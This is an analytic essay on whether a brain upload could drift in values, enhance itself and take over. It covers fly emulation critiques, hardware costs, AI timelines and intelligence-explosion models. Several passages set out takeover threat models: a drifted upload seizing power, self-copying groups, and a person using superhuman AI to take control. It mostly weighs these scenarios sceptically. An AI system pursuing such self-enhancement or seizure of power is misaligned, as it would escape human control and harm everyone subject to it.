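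Andregg also credited the uploaded fly with "91% behavior accuracy". The 2024 paper reports the same figure, but for a brain model without a body, and Eon's technical account gives no score for the embodied fly. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), an investor's blog post, still repeats the figure as a measure of the fly's walking and grooming.

Critics objected mainly that the simulated body produced most of the behavior. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that in a real fly about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn commands into leg movements, and that Eon simulated none of them. A short script telling the fly to groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk forward would have produced much the same video.

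Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington showed how misleading such a video can be. *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, an article in The Transmitter, reports that the team connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked realistically. Eon built its fly somewhat differently, but in both cases a realistic walk is little evidence that the brain model is right. Shiu largely accepted the point, telling The Transmitter that Eon's fly was not a "full blown copy" and that he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model".

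The same caution applies to *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), which builds the fly's wiring into a controller and trains it to move a simulated body. Training can make many different networks produce walking, so the controller has to outperform versions with shuffled wiring before its success can be attributed to the fly's wiring. The criticism of the video does not undermine Shiu and colleagues' feeding experiment, which did include such a comparison.

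Better maps should allow fairer tests. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map of the fly's entire nervous system, published in *Nature* in June 2026, that shows many local circuits working together to coordinate behaviour. If much of the control is local, replacing the fly's nerve cord with ready-made controllers removes part of what determines its behaviour.

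### How a copy could drift away from the original

Suppose a laboratory scans a kind and sensible woman perfectly and models her fast signalling correctly, but gets her plasticity rules slightly wrong. On the first day her upload might be indistinguishable from her, because its memories and habits come from the scan. But each new experience would change its synapses slightly differently than it would have changed hers. After a few years it might be a noticeably different person, even if nobody had tried to enhance it.

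How far an emulation drifts depends partly on whether its errors cancel out. If each day's learning left a certain type of synapse 0.1 per cent too strong or too weak at random, the typical total error after a year would be only about 1.9 per cent (0.1 × √365). If learning always made those synapses 0.1 per cent too strong, the errors would compound to 44 per cent over the year (1.001³⁶⁵ ≈ 1.44). An upload running ten times faster than a human brain would reach that point in about five weeks. Brains have ways of keeping synapses within bounds, and a good emulation would copy these mechanisms, but it could get them slightly wrong too.

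Commenters on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* disagreed about how well imperfect uploads would work. One was optimistic because artificial neural networks keep working after pruning or added noise, and brains evolved to cope with noise. Another replied that such damage is mostly independent from one place to the next, whereas an overlooked signalling pathway would distort the whole brain at once. The second argument seems stronger for plasticity rules, because an emulation would apply the same mistaken rule to millions of similar synapses.

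Drift need not lead to hostility. Most small errors in modelling a brain would probably leave the upload confused, depressed or ill before they made it ruthless, and a confused upload is unlikely to be able to take over the world. The dangerous errors are again those that weaken sympathy but spare reasoning. For example, if the model made being liked less rewarding than it should be, the upload might slowly stop caring what people thought of it while remaining an excellent engineer. Nobody yet knows whether an imperfect upload would lose its values or its abilities first. Another commenter raised this question and suggested using animals to find out.

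Machine learning could introduce similar errors. A laboratory that lacked some of the biological data might train substitutes for the missing parts until the upload behaved as the original person did in recordings. Like the chatbot trained on a diary, these simulated parts of the emulation could fail in situations unlike the recorded ones, such as having power over everyone else.

Fly researchers already fill gaps in this way. Lappalainen and colleagues knew the wiring of part of the fly's visual system but not the properties of its neurons, so they trained a model of about 45,000 neurons to detect motion in film clips. After training, the model responded much like real fly neurons. But part of such a match can come from the training itself. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) reports Dhiman's finding that a fly vision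 model's advantage over randomly rewired networks largely disappeared when all of them started training from the same random values.

### Testing for divergence

No emulation could match a brain spike for spike for long, because tiny differences grow. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested the more reasonable standard of accepting any deviation smaller than the brain's own variation when it faces the same situation repeatedly. A laboratory can measure that variation in a fly by running the same trial many times.

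A behavioural match is not enough, as the digital sphinx shows. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that testers should compare internal activity with that of a living animal, including when the animal is idle. It also asks whether the upload has the memories of one individual. Researchers could test for individuality in flies fairly soon. Even genetically identical flies differ in their habits, and some consistently prefer to turn left or right for days. A laboratory could record one fly's preference, scan its brain, and check whether the emulation kept the same preference for as long as living flies do. Training the fly before the scan and the emulation afterwards would test both memory and the rules for learning.

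Current benchmarks cover much shorter periods. In ZAPBench, a standard test for models of the larval zebrafish brain, a model uses 10 seconds of recorded activity to predict the next 30 seconds for more than 70,000 neurons. In worms, Simeon and colleagues trained networks on recordings from 284 animals and could predict activity about 14 seconds ahead. They estimated that reaching two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. An emulation does not need to predict exact activity to preserve someone's character, but these figures show how little long-term data there is to test against.

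Long-term tests of a human upload would be even harder, because a destructive scan leaves no living original for comparison. Friends could say whether the upload seemed like the original person in the first week. But after ten years even a perfect copy would have changed, and nobody could know how the original would have changed in the same situation. Running the upload faster would not help much, because it would need a social life that ran at the same speed.

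One partial solution is to run several copies from the same scan, each with a different set of plausible plasticity rules, and give them similar experiences. If their values diverge, the uncertainty about the rules matters. If their values stay similar, that is reassuring but not conclusive, because every version might contain the same mistake. The testers could also only expose the copies to temptations that are safe to create, which rules out real power over other people.

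## Hardware, speed, and whether uploads would arrive before superhuman AI

On current hardware, the first upload would probably need tens of thousands of AI chips, cost tens of thousands of dollars an hour, and think at human speed or a few times faster. It would probably arrive after AI systems that outperform people at most mental work, whereas in Bostrom's scenario, uploads come first. Better chips or compressed models could make uploads much cheaper, and a long halt to AI development could let uploads arrive first.

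### Computing power and memory

The computing power an upload needs depends on how much biological detail it must simulate, which nobody knows. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ arithmetic operations per second. Zanichelli and colleagues narrowed this to two reference cases. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The more detailed one gives each neuron five compartments with Hodgkin–Huxley channels, and its synapses weaken with use and recover over seconds.

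The least demanding models of a human brain need relatively little computation. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) puts them at about 50,000 operations per neuron per second, or 4.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for 86 billion neurons. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 67 trillion operations per second of the kind brain models need, so about 64 of them could do the arithmetic in real time.

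In the detailed case, the usual method updates every neuron and synapse every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times a second. Each synapse update takes about eight operations, so 170 trillion synapses need 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. The neurons add only about 2 per cent. Meeting the total would take roughly 200,000 H100s.

Zanichelli and colleagues thought this was within reach of the largest AI clusters, such as xAI's Colossus, which then had 100,000 H100s and a theoretical peak of about 10²⁰ operations per second. But chips reach that peak only when multiplying large, dense tables of numbers, as AI models do. Running a brain model involves small, scattered updates, and for these the same cluster could perform about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, half of what the detailed case needs.

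Most of those updates are unnecessary. Human neurons typically fire between 0.5 and 4 times a second, so a given synapse receives no spike in nearly every step. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, then calculates what happened since the last one. This takes about 100 operations per spike. At one spike a second, the synapses need 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, and the neurons, which still need constant updating, take 3 × 10¹⁷. The total falls about 44-fold, to the equivalent of fewer than 5,000 H100s. Tracking so many events would cancel part of that gain.

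Memory then becomes the main problem. The program has to keep the state of every synapse ready for use, even idle ones. In the detailed case, each synapse takes about 16 bytes, and long-term learning roughly doubles that because the program must also track the slow changes that store memories. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory and rents for about $2 an hour.

| What the model stores | Memory (petabytes) | H100s needed | Cost per hour |
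|---|---|---|---|
| Every synapse, without long-term learning | 2.7 | 34,000 | $68,000 |
| Every synapse, with long-term learning | 5.4 | 68,000 | $136,000 |
| The same, with less precise numbers | 3.5 | 44,000 | $88,000 |
| The same, without the weakest 40 per cent or so of synapses | 2 | 25,000 | $50,000 |

The cheapest version deletes about 70 trillion of a person's synapses, assuming that the weak ones matter little. Nobody has tested that assumption in a detailed brain model. Even if the pruned upload reasoned normally, its temper or loyalties might have changed. Saving money on hardware could therefore introduce the kind of copying error that makes an upload dangerous.

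These requirements are large but realistic. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, about as much as one upload with long-term learning would need at full precision. Some newer AI chips hold 288 gigabytes each, so about 19,000 of them would be enough. But even the cheapest version in the table would cost about $440 million to run for a year.

### How fast an upload could think

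An upload that runs five times as fast as a brain does five hours of thinking in an hour, but its computers have to finish each simulation step in a fifth of the time. If each step covers 100 microseconds of brain activity, an upload running N times faster than real time needs each step computed within 100/N microseconds.

If the upload ran on 25,000 H100s, each chip would handle about 3.4 million neurons, and each neuron would take 345 operations per step. With lower-precision numbers, a chip can do about 130 trillion operations a second, so this work would take nine microseconds. At five times real time, each step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves 11 for everything else. At ten times real time, each step lasts ten microseconds, which leaves less than one. That is about the time a message takes to travel between two machines and back, so the upload could not run at ten times real time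 on this hardware.

Even five times may be optimistic, because the chips also have to fetch data about each synapse that receives a spike. If neurons fire once a second on average, each chip has to read and rewrite about 16 megabytes per step. That would take 5.5 microseconds at the memory's top speed, but scattered data usually move at only 10 to 30 per cent of that speed, which would take 18 to 55 microseconds. Only the lower end of that range fits into a 20-microsecond step, and even that would not fit at a higher firing rate.

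Adding chips would speed up the upload until communication between them became the limit. Doubling the number of chips halves the arithmetic each has to do, so the upload might run at ten times real time for $100,000 an hour. Each hour of its thinking would still cost $10,000, the same as at five times real time on half the chips. At 100 times real time, each simulation step would last one microsecond, which is as long as it takes to send a single message. Programmers could loosen that limit somewhat by having the chips communicate less often. Signals between real neurons take time to arrive (1.8 milliseconds in Shiu and colleagues' fly model), so the chips may not have to exchange spikes after every step.

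The links between chips are also improving slowly. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, but memory bandwidth only 1.6-fold and the bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. At 1.4-fold every two years, a tenfold gain takes about 14 years.

These limits make it less plausible that an upload could gain an overwhelming lead and take over by living through centuries while its opponents slept. An upload that ran at five times human speed would gain only four extra years of thought in each calendar year. That would help a single engineer a great deal, but it would be a small advantage against a company with a thousand engineers.

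### The largest simulations so far

Moving data between chips limited the speed of the largest brain simulation to date. Jianfeng Feng of Fudan University and his colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,012 graphics chips, using MRI scans of Feng's own brain to set the density of neurons in each region and the connections between regions. Schons reports that the model took about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity, or 120 times slower than real time. The simulated neurons were simple enough that the arithmetic alone would require fewer than a hundred modern chips.

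The simulation was also less demanding than an upload would be. It had about 50 trillion synapses, or 600 per neuron, whereas Schons's best guess for a real brain is about 2,000 per neuron. Its 14,012 chips had 16 gigabytes of memory each. The total, 0.22 petabytes, is about a ninth of what even the pruned upload would need.

The team invented the model's detailed wiring because an MRI scan shows bundles of fibres, not synapses, so the model is not a copy of Feng's brain. They converted its spikes into the signal an MRI scanner would pick up and found a moderate correlation with Feng's real scans. In 2021 Japanese researchers had simulated 68 billion neurons of the cerebellum, the densely packed region at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. Both projects were more a test of computers than of theories of the brain.

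### Specialised chips and compressed models

Neuromorphic chips, which imitate the layout of a nervous system and are built for event-driven work, could avoid some of these bottlenecks. Intel's Hala Point system, installed at Sandia National Laboratories, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take about 75 such systems to match the number of neurons in a human brain and more than 1,300 to match the number of synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues add that Hodgkin–Huxley neurons are hard to run in an event-driven way because their voltages change continuously, and that the chips' advantage shrinks in dense networks with many spikes.

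A compressed model could make a much bigger difference. In 2020 Joe Carlsmith estimated that about 10¹⁵ operations per second would probably be enough to match the brain's abilities, if someone found an efficient method. That would take about 15 H100s, which cost about $30 an hour in total. Such a model would also spend much less time passing messages between chips, so it could probably run many times faster than a person.

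One approach is distillation, in which developers train a small neural network to imitate a larger model. They might copy an upload's reactions over a few seconds with fairly little computation, because each second of the full model's activity provides a lot of training data. Copying how its beliefs and attachments change over years would be harder. To produce the examples, the developers might have to run the full upload, which may be a person, through years of experience.

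Distillation also weakens the reason for calling the result an upload. Like the chatbot trained on a diary, the small network would be a simulation, and it might behave quite differently from the original person once it had power over others.

So the cheap, fast upload that runaway self-enhancement seems to need is also the one whose values would be hardest to vouch for. Someone could still build it, and a laboratory paying $50,000 an hour would have good reason to try.

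### When might uploads arrive?

Schons, a lead author on the 2025 survey, gives the most explicit forecast. With generous funding and no major setbacks, he expects a mouse emulation in the mid-2030s and a human one in the late 2040s. His more cautious estimate is 10 to 20 years later for the mouse and 20 to 50 years later for the human, with the human emulation arriving between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

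The gap between mouse and human comes mostly from scale, since a human brain has about a thousand times as many neurons. If costs halve every two years, as they roughly have in computing, a thousandfold reduction would take 20 years. If they fall as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing did, it could take fewer than ten years. Schons leans towards the slower estimate because researchers cannot use many of their best tools on people, such as genes that make neurons light up when they fire.

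His forecast also relies on an unproven method. On current trends, recording every neuron in a living mouse brain is decades away, and doing so in a person may be impossible. Modellers would therefore have to infer neurons' behaviour from the scan. Schons calls this the most promising path but warns that it might fail entirely. He also leaves open how accurate an emulation must be to preserve a particular person, so even a successful human emulation might not be an upload.

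The 2008 roadmap is less useful for setting a date because its range for computing power is so wide. If processing speed keeps tripling every two years, getting from the bottom of that range to the top will take about 63 years.

Enthusiasts for brain preservation are fairly confident that emulation will work, but not that it will come soon. The 22 practitioners surveyed by McKenzie and colleagues put the chance that emulation would ever be technically able to revive people preserved by 2025 at 62 per cent on average, and 14 of them expected it to be available before any other method of revival. The question had no deadline, so success in 2300 would count. The neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues gave a median date of around 2125, which is later than even Schons's cautious estimate.

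All these forecasts depend on money. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. Schons thinks $100 million could produce a well-validated emulation of an insect in three to eight years. If emulation received the hundreds of billions of dollars now going into AI, it would probably arrive much sooner, but some of the steps have to happen in order, and nobody is proposing to spend that much.

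### When might superhuman AI arrive?

Forecasts now put advanced AI much earlier than they used to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The review defines AGI mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Markets and computing-power models put their central estimates in the 2030s.

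Of these methods, a 2023 survey of AI researchers gave the latest date for machines that outperform people at every task, with a median of 2047. Schons expects a human emulation at about that time if everything goes well. So even if AI took as long as those researchers expected, emulation would need good luck to arrive as early.

Newer evidence points to much earlier dates for AI. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, the evaluation organisation METR (November 2026) estimated the length of task that AI models can complete half the time, measured by the time a skilled person would need. On its mostly software-based tasks, that length was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now manage up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set, and the figure is doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year.

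Sarma and colleagues suggested that forecasters should abandon their longer timelines if AI systems could independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. Two working weeks are about 80 hours, and if METR's trend continues, models will complete tasks of that length with a 50 per cent success rate in the spring of 2027. The trend could slow, and succeeding half the time on tasks with checkable answers is not the same as replacing an engineer. But AI progress would have to slow enormously for emulation to catch up, since researchers have not yet emulated a complete worm.

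The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects no such slowdown unless people choose one. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), its forecasters all judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. They relied mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading laboratory, and that estimate could be wrong. Even if these forecasts are twenty years too early, such AI would arrive around the date of Schons's optimistic forecast for emulation.

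*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters about "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. Of these, 89 per cent thought digital minds were unlikely to appear before AGI, and the median estimate of the probability that they would was 27.5 per cent. Participants rated brain simulations as the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but expected the first digital minds to come from machine learning.

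Uploads are only one kind of digital mind, so the experts' probability for uploads should be lower still. The comparison is imperfect because a working upload could do a person's mental work and might itself count as AGI. Caviola and Saad also warn that they probably recruited too many people who take digital minds seriously, which makes the low figure more striking.

Bostrom's opening supposition therefore looks very unlikely to hold under ordinary conditions. Uploads would come first only if emulation arrived decades ahead of its most optimistic detailed forecast, or if AI development stalled or stopped.

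### How advanced AI could bring uploads sooner

Superhuman AI might make uploads possible much earlier than the forecasts above suggest. It could trace and proofread neurons, design experiments and write better simulation software, tasks that make up most of the skilled labour in emulation research. The remaining delays would come from chemistry, biology and manufacturing.

Working out the rules by which neurons learn could take the longest. A laboratory can measure how a neuron changes by growing human neurons in a dish, stimulating them, and then preserving them to read their chemistry. The neurons take one to three months to mature, regardless of the experimenter's intelligence, and each can be measured only once, at a cost of perhaps $30 to $100. Nobody knows how many measurements would be needed, but a million would cost around $100 million including equipment, and a hundred million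 would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

AI might instead work out the rules by simulating the molecules inside a synapse, but this currently takes far too much computing time. When Bartol and colleagues simulated one chain of chemical reactions in a single dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a neuron that receives a signal, ten seconds of activity took about 2,400 processor-hours. At that rate, an hour would take about 860,000 processor-hours, and a useful model would need many more reactions. However, AI could find faster methods of calculation, whereas it cannot make cells grow much faster.

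Next, a careful team would spend several more months scanning and emulating at least one mouse to check whether the scans were collecting the right information. A human brain would then need weeks of chemical preparation before imaging. To finish the imaging in three months, the team would need about 64,000 of the fast microscopes that nobody has yet built.

If everything worked the first time, the whole process might take about six months. A year or more seems more realistic, and a team that also tested monkeys or checked for slow changes in personality would need longer. The six-month estimate assumes someone would spend around $10 billion on equipment even though AI offered many other uses for the money.

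An upload made this way would start out behind AI. If AI kept improving at the rate METR measured, the length of the tasks it could handle would grow another tenfold during a year of work on the upload. The 25,000 chips running one upload could instead run between 1,500 and 3,000 copies of an AI model that needs 8 to 16 chips. Being software would not by itself let the upload outpace everyone else, because its AI competitors would also be software and would probably be easier to improve.

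The scenario could still happen in a different form. Someone who controlled a superhuman AI might order it to upload and enhance them, then keep the technology from everyone else. The result could closely resemble Bostrom's despot, but the decisive advantage would have come from controlling the AI, and the person might have been able to seize power without uploading.

### What a long halt to AI would change

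A halt to AI development is the most plausible way for uploads to come first, but its effect would depend on when it began. If governments stopped AI before it could do much neuroscience, emulation would advance at roughly its present pace, and the halt would have to last until the late 2040s even on Schons's optimistic forecast. If the halt had a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a one in three chance of lasting 22 years.

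If the halt began later, when AI could already do expert research but was not yet far beyond human control, it might need to last only a year or so. This estimate assumes that the rules allowed existing AI systems to work on emulation at full speed. Even with a 5 per cent chance of collapse each month, the halt would have a 54 per cent chance of lasting 12 months.

A long halt could also slow emulation. Schons left hardware off his list of necessary projects because he expected demand from AI and general computing to improve chips anyway. If AI companies stopped building larger systems, chipmakers would have less reason to invest in the memory and fast connections that uploads need.

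A government worried about software that improves itself might reasonably include uploads in the ban, since a self-enhancing upload poses a similar danger. If it banned only AI, laboratories and investors shut out of AI might move into emulation. The first upload would then face no superhuman AI that could compete with it or help restrain it, which is the situation Bostrom described.

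## How an upload could enhance itself, and whether the process would accelerate

An upload could probably do several times as much work by using copies of itself well. Becoming more intelligent would be much harder, because someone would have to improve a brain that nobody fully understands. The runaway in Bostrom's scenario also requires each improvement to make the next one easier or quicker to find, and there is no good evidence on whether that would happen.

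*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) lists ways a mind on a computer might outperform a biological one. It could have faster and larger hardware, better mental algorithms, new mental modules and editable motivation. It could copy itself, cooperate closely with its copies, share skills with them, and perhaps get rid of human biases. Speed and copying mainly require hardware, but Sotala concluded that nearly all the other advantages depend on how easy the mind is to modify.

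### Running faster

Sotala points out that a mind running only 10 per cent faster than its rivals gains more than a month of thinking time every year. But extra time is little help with a problem that the original person could never have solved. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, does not count extra speed as extra intelligence.

Much of an upload's research would also depend on things it could not hurry, such as laboratory experiments and deliveries of new chips. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Sotala applies to digital minds, shows how much such delays matter. If a fraction f of a job goes n times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

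1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If nine-tenths of the work is thinking and one-tenth is waiting, an upload running at five times human speed, which is about the most that current chips could manage, would finish the work 3.6 times as fast as a human. At a million times human speed, it would finish only ten times as fast.

### Making copies

The same formula applies when copies divide a project among themselves. If a thousand copies can share nine-tenths of the work, they will finish it 9.9 times as fast as one copy would. They would need about 25 million H100 chips, costing $50 million an hour. Sotala mentions that this limit on speed is partly offset because people with more processors often take on a bigger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner. A thousand copies could test a thousand ideas for a better upload at once, even if no single test went any faster.

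Copies of one person would also start with the same knowledge and the same blind spots. A thousand copies of an engineer would probably make a worse research team than a thousand different engineers, at least until they had time to specialise. And Sotala warns that uploads might cooperate no better than people do now.

An easier method is to copy an upload at its best. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggested saving an upload's state regularly and finding the moment when it was most productive, perhaps rested and absorbed in its work. For each short job, the operators would run a new copy from that moment and delete it afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than about an hour. Longer jobs are harder because a copy that has learned enough to be useful may also be tired, so the operators would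 have to save new snapshots as the work went on.

This scheme works only if the copies accept deletion. Shulman used the word "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He expected such groups to outcompete uploads that cared mainly about their own survival. A selfish upload of the kind Bostrom feared might have trouble with its own copies, which would be just as selfish.

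Education could bring gains that build on one another, whereas using peak states raises output only once. Shulman imagined teaching thousands or millions of copies in different ways, testing them, and using the best performer as the template for the next round. A teacher can't try two methods on the same biological pupil from the same starting point, but could do so with an upload as often as the budget allowed. Because the approach relies on ordinary learning, it is less likely to cause damage than editing the brain, but it can't take the upload beyond what a human brain can learn. It also needs accurate plasticity rules, which nobody has.

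### Changing the brain

Adding neurons is the most direct way to go past human limits. Sotala notes that brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species. But in people with larger brains, the neurons formed useful connections over many years of childhood, and neurons added to an adult emulation would not have developed this way. With too few connections they might be useless, and with too many excitatory ones they could cause something like a seizure. The upload would also need time to learn to use the new neurons, as a child does.

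New modules might be more useful than extra general-purpose tissue. Sotala describes a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for a "codic cortex", which would do for computer code what the visual cortex does for scenes. Just as people easily recognise a blue object in yellow or red light, an upload with this module might easily see that two differently written programs do the same thing. A module that was good at designing further modules would be especially valuable, because everything built with it would benefit.

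Connecting the module to the brain so that the rest of the brain could use it may be harder than building it. If the module were essentially an AI system, biological people could use the same system through a screen. They would work with it more slowly than the upload, whose advantage would come only from its closer connection to the system.

Structural editing ranges from changing a single receptor to rebuilding a brain region. Shulman suggested altering the emulation to mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. An upload has large advantages over a surgical patient, because its operators can make exactly the change they intended, reverse it, or restart from a backup. They could also remove fatigue and boredom, if these turn out to have separable causes in the brain. Such edits can easily go wrong. Sotala gives the example of an upload that relieves its grief by making itself believe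 its dead friends are alive, and then no longer wants to correct the delusion.

This kind of redesign has greatly improved software. Sotala cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. But people had written those algorithms and could read them, whereas nobody designed or documented the brain.

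Evolution gives some guidance about which changes might work. If a small change made brains much better without demanding much of the body, it would probably have evolved already. Changes that demanded too much of the body are more promising, because an upload's brain is not limited by the size of the birth canal or the food a forager can gather. That argument favours larger brains and less sleep over subtle rewiring.

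### Searching by trial and error

A laboratory that did not understand the brain well enough to redesign it could use evolutionary search. It would make many copies of an upload, alter each one slightly, test them all and keep the best. Then it would repeat the process with copies of the winners. The method requires a good test and a great many copies.

Shulman expected most alterations to leave the emulation cognitively impaired or mentally ill, so progress would depend on finding the rare exceptions and deleting the failures. An upload who ran this search on itself would have to be willing to create many damaged versions of itself.

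The search would be expensive on current hardware. At about $10,000 per hour of an upload's thinking, a month-long test would cost $7.3 million per copy, or $7.3 billion for a thousand copies. If developers could compress an upload to run on 15 chips, the same tests would cost about $22 million, which many companies could afford.

Some useless alterations would also pass the test by luck. Suppose testers try a thousand alterations, only one of which is a real improvement, and each useless one has a 1 per cent chance of passing. About ten useless ones will then pass along with the improvement. Retesting those eleven copies would remove nearly all the useless ones with little extra testing. Slow damage is much harder to detect. A copy might do brilliant research for a month but become psychotic in its third year, and testers would need a three-year test to find out.

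An altered mind has to live through any test of its abilities, and the time this takes is a serious objection to any very sudden runaway. Faster hardware shortens the wait, and shortcuts might too. If researchers learned which patterns of brain activity predicted good work, they could reject most bad copies within minutes. But a shortcut that works on ordinary brains may fail on altered ones, and none exists yet for original research, the ability that matters most here.

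Suppose each generation needs a year of subjective time for training and testing. An upload running at five times human speed would complete five generations in a calendar year. If each generation raised ability by 2 per cent, the upload's ability would grow by about 10 per cent a year. That would be extraordinary by biological standards, but rivals would have years to respond.

### The argument for an intelligence explosion

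The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument for runaway growth in machine intelligence in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity, and called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and Good argued that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

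Chalmers split the argument into three premises: AI will reach human level, soon afterwards AI will be more intelligent than any human, and soon after that AI will be as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise assumes that nothing intervenes, such as a war or a decision to stop.

An upload would satisfy the first premise, since Chalmers counts emulations as AI. The second premise, however, relies on people creating AI by an "extendible" method, meaning one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Chalmers doubted that brain emulation is such a method, because making an already accurate emulation more accurate does not make it cleverer. He thought emulations might still help to find another method, by working quickly or in large groups, or by showing researchers how the brain works. That method might produce a better AI program without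 improving the upload itself.

The third premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations produce a hundredfold gain. But if the gain halves each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

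In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom turned the argument into an equation. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* gives it as:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard progress is. Bostrom expected recalcitrance to fall once the first human emulation worked, because the team could then concentrate on changing software instead of scanning tissue. He also expected diminishing returns later.

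The feedback becomes strong at what Bostrom called the crossover, when the system does most of the work of improving itself. Before then, making the system more capable barely speeds up its improvement. If an upload is one of a thousand equally productive researchers, making it 10 per cent more productive adds 0.01 per cent to the total effort. An upload that arrived when AI systems were already doing most research would be a long way from its crossover.

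Bostrom thought the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, though he did not rule out decades. The short end of that range is hard to believe for an upload. In a takeoff lasting a week, an upload running at five times human speed would have five weeks to think, and nobody could redesign and retest a brain in that time.

### A model of the feedback

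A simple equation shows how much depends on the strength of the feedback:

dI/dt = cI^k

I is the upload's ability, starting at 1, and dI/dt is how fast it rises. The constant c sets the initial pace. With c = 0.1 per year, ability at first grows at 10 per cent a year, as in the example of evolutionary search. The exponent k determines how the pace changes as ability increases.

| k | Ability doubles after | Rises tenfold after | Rises a thousandfold after |
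|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 43 years | 612 years |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 23 years | 69 years |
| 2 | 5 years | 9 years | 9.99 years |

The three cases look similar at first and then diverge. When k is 0.5, each doubling takes longer than the one before, and when k is 1, every doubling takes the same time. When k is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and ability becomes infinite after ten years. That can't happen in reality, so some limit that the equation leaves out would have to stop the growth first.

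The exponent k combines two effects. A more intelligent upload gets more research done, but the remaining improvements may be harder to find. If research output rises in proportion to ability, k = 1 means that each unit of improvement takes the same amount of work. A fourfold rise in ability doubles the work needed for the next unit if k = 0.5, and cuts it to a quarter if k = 2.

The value of c is also a guess. If progress depended only on thinking, running the upload five times faster would raise c to 0.5 and divide all the times in the table by five. The explosive case would then reach its limit in two years. Time spent waiting for hardware or experiments would weaken this effect.

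The clearest case for k = 2 is a 1996 argument by Yudkowsky, quoted by Chalmers, in which computing speed doubles after every two years of the researchers' own thinking time. If the researchers run on the computers they design, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the whole series ends within four years. Each year of thinking yields the same percentage gain, but a faster mind fits more of those years into a calendar year. Sotala adds that this could continue only until a bottleneck appeared, such as the time needed to build the computers. An upload would probably meet that bottleneck in the first cycle, when it had to wait for a factory to make its new chips.

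### Why nobody knows the value of k

Measuring k for brains would require several rounds in which an enhanced brain enhanced itself further, and nobody has completed even one. People have become better at research through education, writing and computers, but, as Sotala notes, the core of the human brain has stayed the same.

There is also no agreed scale for measuring ability, and Chalmers acknowledged that whether his argument works depends on the scale. If an upload's ability doubles every seven years, then on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts as one point, it gains one point every seven years and shows no acceleration. A takeover would depend on what the upload could do at each stage, and a rising score is not enough to determine that. Chalmers also warned that an ability which feeds on itself, such as programming, might not bring other abilities with it, so an upload could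 become superb at editing brains but remain an ordinary negotiator.

Chalmers's main evidence for proportionality was Alan Turing. He argued that a relatively small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person would design nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, made two good replies. Many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but less able to design a computer, so intelligence and design ability are not the same thing. And one example from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, can't show that large returns would continue through many rounds of improvement.

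### Would the gains dry up?

Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas become harder to find, because people find the easy ones first. For every billion inflation-adjusted dollars that drug companies spent on research, American regulators approved more than forty drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. A more intelligent upload would find improvements faster, but it would also run out of easy ones sooner.

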